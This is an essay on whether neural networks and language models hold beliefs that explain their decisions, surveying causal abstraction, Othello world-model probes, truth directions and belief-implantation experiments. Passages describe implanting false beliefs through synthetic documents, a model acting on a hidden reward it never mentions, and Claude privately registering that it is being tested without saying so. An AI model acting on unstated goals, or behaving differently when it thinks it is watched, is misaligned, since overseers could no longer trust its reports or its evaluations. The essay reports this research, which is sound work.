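The argument concerns counterfactuals about a network's beliefs, not its inputs. Anyone can test a different input by entering the code for another statement and reading the answer. But suppose someone asks what the network would say about cats if it no longer believed that dogs have fur. An engineer could retrain it with "Dogs have fur" marked false, but retraining would also change the weights behind its other answers, and any of those changes might be responsible for a new answer about cats. An intervention in Woodward's sense changes a variable, and there seems to be no variable for the belief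 that dogs have fur. If so, the question about cats is meaningless, and so is the claim that a lender's network refused an applicant because it took her job to be insecure and not because it took her debts to be too high.

### Do beliefs have to be separate?

Some critics replied that the separate states are in the activations, not the weights. When the network received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other statements produced other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last even when people aren't thinking about them. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a pattern of activation exists only while the network processes the input that produces it. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but it depends on the same weights as all its other dispositions.

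This answer works for standing beliefs, but decisions often have to be explained by shorter-lived ones. The loan officer formed her belief about the applicant when she read his file, and needed it only until she refused him. A network could form a similar judgement in its activations. Ramsey and colleagues also objected that a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. But one pattern can carry several pieces of information, much as one sound wave carries both a flute and a cello, and an engineer may be able to filter out either instrument.

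The philosopher Andy Clark replied instead that beliefs can be individual causes without being separate parts of a network. He proposed that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency services would not have called without believing there was a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur.

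In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objected that this test fails when a person has a second belief in reserve. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause. As with the bank's age rule, the remedy is to remove the back-up belief about the hotel and then see whether changing the belief about the train makes a difference. This requires changing each belief without changing the other, so Clark's proposal still needs beliefs that can vary separately, although they need not occupy different parts of the network.

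An interpretationist can drop even this requirement, because interpretationists hold that no discovery about how a well-behaved system stores information could show that it lacks beliefs. This lets them keep attributing both beliefs to Clouseau, but they must give up the claim that he acted on one and not the other.

Stich later lost confidence in the inference that if common sense is wrong about beliefs, then beliefs don't exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets still existed. Stich came to think that there is often no fact about how wrong a theory must be before the things it describes count as unreal. So even if our beliefs are less separate than we suppose, we may still have them.

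Ramsey and colleagues conceded in 1990 that a network might store its beliefs separately in a hidden code, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument. At the time, they could reasonably leave it to their critics to find one, but the concession has become more important since.

### Swapping one value for another

Researchers now look for such codes with a method called causal abstraction. They write down a simple model of how a network might reach its answers, match each variable in the model to part of the network, and test whether changing that part has the effect the model predicts.

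*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *x* + *y*, holds the result at some location, and then adds *z*. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at that location, which should stand for 9. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces the activations there with the recorded ones, and lets the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the answer will be 9 + 3 = 12, while other hypotheses can predict other answers.

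| What the location holds | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| *x* alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| the whole sum | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

One swap isn't enough, because a network that stored *y* + *z* at that location would also output 12 (1 + 5 + 6). The researcher has to repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The proportion of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses to measure how closely a network fits a model.

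This swap test is stronger than training a probe, a small separate model that reads information from a network's activations. A probe might recover *x* + *y* from activations that have no influence on the answer, whereas a swap changes the answer only if later parts of the network respond to what was replaced.

The early version of the method assumed that each variable has its own group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong with a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and it should answer yes only if both are 1. Suppose that *x*₁ = 1 means an applicant has a job, *x*₂ = 1 means she has repaid earlier loans, and an output above zero means approval. With rounded weights, the network computes:

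*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8

The simple model has one variable for "has a job" and another for "has repaid", and it approves an applicant if both are true. Take an applicant who has repaid her loans but has no job. According to the model, replacing her job variable with that of someone who meets both conditions should get her approved. Replacing *h*₁ in the same way doesn't get her approved, so *h*₁ is not the job variable.

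| | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant without a job (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | refuse |
| Applicant with both (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | approve |
| First applicant, *h*₁ swapped | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | refuse |
| First applicant, rotated value swapped | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | approve |

The swap fails because each hidden unit mixes the two facts. If we plot *h*₁ and *h*₂ as a point on a sheet of paper, the network has simply turned the point (*x*₁, *x*₂) through 20 degrees. Turning it back gives two new values:

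*job* = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂

*repaid* = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂

For the first applicant, *job* is 0 and *repaid* is 1. If an engineer changes *job* to 1, leaves *repaid* at 1 and converts back, *h*₁ becomes 0.60 and *h*₂ becomes 1.28, and the network approves her. The engineer can change one fact without changing the other, even though both units encode both facts.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a larger network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find it by training. They keep the network's own weights fixed and adjust the rotation so that the swaps match the simple model as often as possible. They call this distributed alignment search.

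In the loan example, *job* only copies an input, so changing it is the same as changing the file. The main experiment involved a variable that is not an input. A network received four objects and had to determine whether the first two matched and the last two matched, or neither pair did. The search found values for "the first two match" and "the last two match" that behaved exactly as the simple model predicted in every swap. These values could not be broken down into records of the individual objects.

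In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another. The search seemed to find a variable for the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal", but a closer look showed that it only recorded the two words. The method can therefore distinguish a network that has computed a relation from one that has only stored the information needed to compute it.

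This is the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues challenged their critics to find. It supports the reply from activations, at least for these networks. We have to look at experiments with language models to learn whether anyone can change one standing belief in the weights without disturbing others.

### Editing an Othello board

The best-known attempt to change one represented fact inside a network used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. So a player has to know where each player's discs are to know which moves are legal.

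In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. After about 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. They also trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% when the same kind of probe read an untrained network.

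To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed, then ran the remaining layers. They compared the model's top-ranked moves with the moves legal on the edited board, counting every move it wrongly included or left out. The model averaged 2.68 errors per board without the edit and 0.12 with it.

They also created boards that no legal game could produce, and on these boards the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The input is a list of legal moves, so no change to it could have had the same effect. This is a clear case of a state counterfactual without a matching input counterfactual.

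Because the probes had a hidden layer, they might have been working out the board themselves from a record of the moves. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They changed the labels for the squares from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of whoever was about to move. Linear probes then made errors on fewer than 1% of squares in the later layers. Adding or subtracting a probe's direction changed the predicted moves about as reliably as Li's more elaborate edits.

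Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take the relabeling as a warning that results depend on the concepts researchers choose to look for. The relabeling also affects which belief one might attribute to the model, since "This disc belongs to the player about to move" fits its activations better than "This disc is black".

Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard confirmed the main finding in 2025, reporting that seven language models of different designs all learned the layout of the board. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model treats two lists of moves the same way when both lead to the same board, as it should if it relies on the board alone. A model trained on random games nearly always did, but one trained on championship games often did not, although its moves were almost always legal. The Othello experiments show that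 an engineer can change a represented square and predict the result, but they do not show that every model that makes legal moves has one consistent picture of the board. The edited model was also predicting legal moves rather than trying to win, so the edits involve something like a belief but nothing like a desire.

### Can any network be made to fit any model?

A computer search for a matching variable might create the match instead of discovering it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task fits any algorithm for solving it if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be. One assumption is that a layer's activations still determine what the input was. A complicated enough mapping can then create the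 match through its own computation, by recovering the input, computing the variable it was supposed to find, and choosing new activations that lead to the required output.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. The models had to complete sentences with the right name, for example "Juana" when Kristi gives something to Juana. They tested the hypothesis that the models keep track of the order in which the names appear. With flexible mappings, swaps matched this hypothesis perfectly even in language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

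Much of the research therefore tries to prevent false matches by allowing only linear mappings. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and some small networks do not. It also does not rule out false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained linear mappings to find a variable that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman, so that "the woman next to the counter" would be followed by "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, yet the search found a variable that had the required effect when swapped.

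A toy case shows how a swap that appears to change one variable can also change another. Suppose a network holds two numbers, *g* for gender (−1 for a man, +1 for a woman) and *n* for grammatical number (−1 for singular, +1 for plural), and uses only *n* to choose the verb. A linear mapping can describe the same activations by *g* and *g* − *n*. For "the man", both *g* and *n* are −1, so *g* − *n* is 0. If we swap in *g* = +1 from "the woman" and hold *g* − *n* at 0, *n* must become +1, and the verb becomes plural. The swap appears to change only gender, but it also changes grammatical number directly, so it breaks Woodward's condition that an intervention must not affect the outcome by another route.

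Sutter and colleagues found a more misleading case in arithmetic, where the rule was plausible. When Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, adds 27 and 64, it might record that the 7 and the 4 produce a carry. If it does, replacing that record with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a pair of directions in the model's activations that allowed such swaps. But when they removed both directions, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model evidently did not depend on them, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The direction that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, which was another reason for suspicion. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could be aligned.

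Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer another answer in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm in a trivial sense under almost any mapping, but argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in cases that weren't used to find the match. The flexible mappings in the experiment with names failed this test because they stopped working on sentences with new names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira. Likewise, a variable that supposedly represents job security should have the same effect for applicants in occupations that weren't used to find it.

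This standard also allows for false beliefs. Geiger and colleagues say that a state that represents something must carry information the system uses and must be capable of being wrong. If a network treats two different objects as the same and gives a wrong answer, we could always devise a more complicated model that fits the mistake exactly. But if we prefer the simpler model, which fits nearly every case, we can say that the network went wrong because it misrepresented the objects.

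These answers refute the general objection, but they also mean that a high success rate for swaps is not enough to show that a network relied on a particular belief. The mapping should also be simple and work on new cases, and removing the variable should damage the network's performance unless another part of the network compensates.

Even then, an explanation with a high average success rate can fail on some inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting inputs by whether swaps between them have the predicted effect, and training a classifier to recognize which new inputs the explanation covers. Swaps that succeed on 90% of files may still fail on a particular applicant's, so a lender that wants to say which belief led to her refusal needs to run the swaps on her file as well.

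## Do language models contain states that work as beliefs?

Swapping activations can show that a network relied on a stored value, but that value may not be a belief. For example, a language model stores whether a subject is plural and uses this to choose the verb form. Believing something involves taking it to be true. Researchers have therefore looked inside language models for a pattern that distinguishes statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and have asked whether the model uses that pattern when it writes.

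Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and there is little reason to think it would want it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside it, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking there. They propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like:

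- Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs, such as the capital of France.
- Coherence requires it to treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, to treat a statement and its negation as opposites, and to cover combinations of statements.
- Uniformity requires the same code for truth in every subject, from cities to arithmetic.
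- Use requires the model to rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief, including interpretationism, do not require an inner representation. They defend uniformity mainly on practical grounds, since a model that marked truth differently in every subject might still track truth, but researchers would not know where to look for those markers.

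### How a truth probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained on the language model's activations. A researcher collects statements known to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". She runs each one through the language model, records the activations at one layer, often at the last token, and trains the probe on these recordings. The simplest kind of probe has the same form as a credit scoring formula, but it uses activations instead of facts about an applicant and outputs the probability that the statement is true.

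Training adjusts the probe's weights until its outputs match the labels, without changing the language model. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the more confidently the probe labels the statement true.

The probe receives only the model's activations, not the sentence, so if it labels new statements correctly, the activations must contain information that correlates with truth. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses that information. The probe might also have learned to detect something other than truth, such as whether a statement is widely believed or easy to verify online, because researchers can only train it on settled facts, which usually have those properties too.

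In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that labeled statements as true or false with high accuracy, but none of their statements contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would score about 50%. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

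Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find beliefs by their coherence, without using any answers. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to make this quantity small:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

*p*⁺ is the probability the probe gives to the statement and *p*⁻ the probability it gives to the negation. The first term penalizes pairs that don't add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from giving 50% to everything. Training a probe this way doesn't require knowing which statements are true, so the training data can include statements nobody can check, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even." But Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile as well. They explain that coherence is too weak a guide because a probe could also get a good score by tracking what most Westerners believe, which is fairly consistent too.

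### Two directions for truth

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that large models have a clear truth direction, although it seemed to differ between ordinary and negated statements about the same cities. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation, finding that models represent truth along two directions. One, which they called the general truth direction, separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. The other also separates them, but the sides are reversed for negated statements.

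A simplified example shows how this would mislead a probe. Suppose each statement has a value of +1 or −1 on each direction.

| Statement | General direction | Direction that negation reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If a probe trains only on statements without "not", the two values always agree, so the training data doesn't favor either one and the probe might simply add them. It then gives every negated statement a score of zero and can't tell the true ones from the false ones. Training on both kinds of statement would push the probe towards the general direction, which Bürger and colleagues found also works on new topics. Friedman and Duede regard the second direction as a departure from human belief, since people don't seem to have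 a way of representing truth that they use only in a few cases. That is a reason not to call the second direction belief, but it doesn't count against the general direction.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a model uses the truth direction. When they asked it whether a statement was true and altered its activations along that direction, the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False" changed. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but the model's task was to judge truth, and a belief should affect other tasks as well. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If someone altered its activations so that it treated "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend something else. They add that the right output often depends on what the model is trying to do, since an honest speaker and a liar both do better with true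 beliefs but say different things.

### Implanting a false belief

Researchers ran more demanding tests of use by training models to believe false claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 such claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, or false reports of events from before or after the end of the model's training data.

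They compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective. For mechanistic editing, they overwrote particular associations in the weights. For synthetic document finetuning, they had a language model write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

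Researchers tried to implant false claims in a language model through prompting, training on documents, and mechanistic editing. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. To test whether the model would use it, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe heat-related safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and document training both led the model to use the false claims in such tasks, except for some of the most absurd claims, while mechanistic editing mostly failed. A false law of gravity affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

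The methods differed most when someone challenged the model. Slocum and colleagues told it that it had been trained on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe". They also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often retracted the claim, but models trained on documents usually maintained it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, noted in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

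The results were weaker for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

The researchers also examined the models' internal states. A probe trained on 200 general-knowledge questions usually classified implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a probe to pick out the false ones, always testing it on a subject it had not seen. It caught most of them, but missed every false claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the false claims. The invented documents contained more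 words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected something like that.

These experiments come closer than any others to testing a state counterfactual about a standing belief. The trained and untrained models receive the same request for oven code, so the different temperatures must come from something that training changed. The design resembles Jensen's experiment in the Dominican Republic, in which boys who learned the true rewards of schooling stayed in school longer. It also has a similar weakness. The documents included supporting background and consequences, so the model may have read about bakery safety instead of working it out. The oven code is better evidence because code is so unlike the documents. The experiments support a coarse statement, such as "If the model had believed that cakes bake at 450°F, it would have set the oven to 450°F".

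It doesn't show that anyone can change a single belief and leave the others alone, which Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought shared storage would prevent. In a later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that training models on documents about one false claim had the side effect of making them worse at separating real things from invented ones, such as a nonexistent river. They tested this by giving models the beginning of a sentence saying whether something was real or fictional, and measuring how strongly they favored "real". Mechanistic editing, the method that aims most directly at individual facts, had been the least successful at producing a belief.

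### A belief that can be switched

Document training requires a new model for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger wanted one model that would believe any claim placed between two markers in its instructions. They generated about ten thousand false claims in 31 subjects, with 200 to 500 documents for each. They then trained Qwen3-8B on these documents, each preceded by its claim between the markers. They included true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the markers as a sign of falsehood. After training, they placed claims the model had never seen between the markers.

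A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that its instructions had supplied it. On simple questions, the original model's responses met this standard 9% of the time, because when it accepted a claim it nearly always said where the claim came from. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably helped, and the rate was lower on false claims from two public collections. The beliefs were also less stable than those from separate training. The model backed down more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

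The model might behave this way only because it had learned to stop mentioning its instructions. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words the activations at a middle layer make the model more likely to produce. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, reports that concepts found with the lens have a causal role in multi-step reasoning. In the original model, the lens detected words such as "wrong" and "mistaken" in response to a false claim. In the trained model, it detected these words no more often for a false claim between the markers than for a true one.

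This is useful evidence against pretense, though a lack of doubt doesn't quite show belief, and the lens can miss things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a revised lens that recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, which was spoiled by noisy measurements. Sutradhar and Roger are more doubtful about a further version of their model, which they rewarded for acting on the claim without naming its source. It scored higher, but they had trained it against the same measure they used to score it, so its high score is less informative.

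The claim between the markers is part of the input, so changing it is an input counterfactual about the whole conversation. The change also counts as a state counterfactual only if the trained model turns the claim into a state that works like its other beliefs. The lens readings and the model's use of claims in unrelated tasks suggest that it often does.

### Keeping a log of a machine's attitudes

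In all these tests, a researcher starts by choosing a claim. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious approach called propositional interpretability. Its central project is to log a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. As a model assessed a loan, the log might record the goal of estimating the applicant's risk, then a judgement that her job is insecure, then a probability of 70% that she will repay. Researchers could use such a log to build a reason explanation without guessing the reasons in advance. Chalmers wrote in 2025 that "we don't yet have any broad and reliable techniques" for producing one.

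Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, present their method as a first step. They treat each unit of a network as a reason for or against various propositions. To find out what a unit favors, they run the network on a sample of cases and record the unit's activation in each. They then treat these activations as evidence that changes the probability of each case. If case *k* had probability *b*ₖ and the unit's activation there is *x*ₖ, the new probability is proportional to *b*ₖ × e^*x*ₖ. The strength of the reason for a proposition is half the logarithm of the change in its odds:

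strength = ½ log(new odds / old odds)

Suppose a sample contains four equally likely loan files, two from people who repaid and two from people who defaulted. A unit has activations of 2 and 1 on the files of those who repaid and 0 on the others. It raises the odds of repayment from 1 to (e² + e¹)/(1 + 1), or about 5.05, and the probability from 50% to 83%. The unit is therefore a reason of strength 0.81 for "this applicant will repay".

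They tested the idea on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this always changed the network's answer. Changing the answer to a chosen digit was harder and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

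The interventions show that these units affect the output, but the strengths measure how closely activations are associated with the labels in a sample. Hornischer and Leitgeb's own example is that black clouds are a reason to expect rain. They are a reason for whoever sees them, but the clouds don't act on that reason. Likewise, a unit that is active for people who repay gives an observer a reason to expect repayment. To show that it is also the network's reason for approving a loan, one would have to show that later layers use it as a sign of repayment rather than of something associated with repayment, such as wealth.

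### Translating activations into text

A newer kind of tool produces something much closer to Chalmers's log. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One turns an activation *h* into a paragraph of English, and the other tries to recover *h* from the paragraph alone. Training reduces the average of:

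‖*h* − recovered *h*‖²

A paragraph that leaves out something important makes *h* harder to recover. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The formula does not require the English to be true. The translations sometimes contain quotes that are not in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be right if it recurred at several tokens. But they could check this only for claims about the text. It is much harder to check whether a translation is right about what the model thinks, so they look for other evidence.

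The researchers' best evidence comes from editing a belief. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the translation of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did after a random change.

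The instructions stayed the same, so this is a state counterfactual in which the model acts differently because it represents the reward differently. The edit contained no instruction to say "odd", so the new answer seems to follow from the new belief and an existing disposition. But replacing "reward" with "penalty" may have changed more than a belief. It might also have directly made even numbers less attractive to the model, much as the loan officer might come to dislike an applicant without changing her estimate of his chances. The model's behavior on this prompt was also brittle, and a similar edit meant to change a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

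Anthropic has used the tool to look for beliefs that its models do not mention. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. The translations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude believed it was being tested, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary use. Because nobody can observe the belief directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure would fall when the tests were rewritten to be more realistic, and it did.

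Anthropic warns that the errors found in claims about the text could extend to claims about the model's reasoning, and its researchers try to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. A single translation is therefore not enough to tell a rejected applicant what a model believed about her. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He considers it more urgent to improve and evaluate tools that inspect activations directly, because reading what models write may now reveal less.

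### Believing and merely accepting

Even an accurate log might record states that only resemble beliefs. Friedman and Duede borrow a distinction between belief and acceptance from Michael Bratman, whose theory of planning inspired belief-desire-intention software. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. For example, if a bank requires its loan officers to ignore undocumented income, an officer may have to assess a waiter as if he earned no tips, even though she believes he does. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay mostly the same across settings, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too crude to tell the two apart, because an accepted claim can also be coherent, appear in many subjects and affect the output.

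Slocum and colleagues' results support them on ordinary probes. Their general-knowledge probe classified many claims as true when a prompt had only supplied them, yet the prompted models often dropped the same claims when challenged. A person who has accepted a claim for the sake of a task behaves the same way. Sutradhar and Roger's original model is an even clearer case, since it worked from the claim it was given and its output identified where the claim came from.

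But the same experiments show how to tell the difference. When told to rely on what they actually believed, models trained on documents kept most of their claims. This separated them from the prompted models, which the ordinary probe did not do. Friedman and Duede recommend this sort of testing across varied situations, so their argument is best read as an objection to relying on probes alone. They also mention philosophers who think that people's beliefs are fragmented, with different ones active in different settings. The model that used the false law of gravity in calculations and rejected it in a text might have fragmented beliefs too, or it might only have accepted the law for calculation.

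The distinction matters less for explaining a single decision than for predicting others. If the loan officer refused the waiter because she treated his tips as zero, she would have lent to him had she counted them, whether or not she believed he earned them. But what she believed matters for predicting what she will do elsewhere, for instance when a friend asks her whether the waiter can afford a holiday. These experiments did not test what happens when the stakes change. One could ask a model trained on the baking claim for a cake recipe, and then for the settings of an oven that might catch fire above 400°F. If the model believes the claim, it should say in both cases that cakes normally bake at 450°F, even if it advises against using that oven.

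## Can a language model's decisions be predicted from its beliefs, and whose beliefs are they?

Interpretationists can test for beliefs without finding them inside a model, by attributing some to it and seeing whether the predictions come true. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran such a test on nine language models. They asked each model many questions about the same case and checked whether a single number, representing how strongly the model believed something, could account for all its answers.

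### Sixteen questions about one patient

The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, where villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would give the higher average response.

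Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, on a five-point scale and as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no threshold or payoffs. The other 12 used four levels of risk, each worded in three ways, as in this set:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
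- Accept or decline a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a real case costs 9 times as much as screening a healthy patient.

All three call for the same decision. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth 9*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero when *p* is above 10%. The loan officer's threshold of 80% came from the same kind of calculation.

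Smolin and Wilder assume that for each case there is a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. The chance of a "yes" to decision question *j* then follows this formula, where logit(*p*) means log(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

logit P(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0

The number α*ⱼ* helps set the degree of belief at which "yes" becomes more likely than "no". The number β*ⱼ* sets how sharply the answer changes around that point. For example, these are the chances of a "yes" for two imaginary models that both switch at 20%:

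| Degree of belief *z* | Sharp model (β = 4) | Vague model (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 57% |

When the question asks for a probability, the formula treats the reply as a noisy reading of *z*:

reported probability ~ Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ)

This is a bell-like or skewed spread of values with an average of *z*, and a larger φ keeps the reports closer to it.

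Without restrictions like these, the test would be worthless, because some number would fit any behavior. A number can have endlessly many digits, so 0.1101… could record the answers yes, yes, no, yes, and so on. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, a higher *z* can only make "yes" more likely. They also treat the answers as independent once *z* is fixed, so *z* has to account for every connection between the answers. If a model's decisions about a patient varied together for some reason unrelated to how likely it considered the disease, one number would fit them badly.

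### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. For each test case, they worked out *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

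The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible curve made almost no difference, so there was no sign that the answers depended on two separate things.

In a harder test, they predicted answers to kinds of question that they had not used to fit the formula. For this they replaced the separate numbers for each question with two shared ones, α and β, and the threshold τ stated or implied in the prompt:

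logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit(*z*) − logit(τ))

The formula now has the same form as the loan officer's rule, because the decision depends on how far the belief is above or below the threshold. The strongest models remained highly predictable even when both the wording and the domain were new, but predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

The three wordings also made it possible to test for framing effects like those Tversky and Kahneman found in people. Weaker models switched to "yes" at different degrees of belief depending on the wording, and often needed to be more confident to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, which also followed the stated thresholds most closely.

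For the best models, the answer to a single question asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive advantage of using all the other answers. So one can estimate the hidden *z* fairly well by asking the model for a probability.

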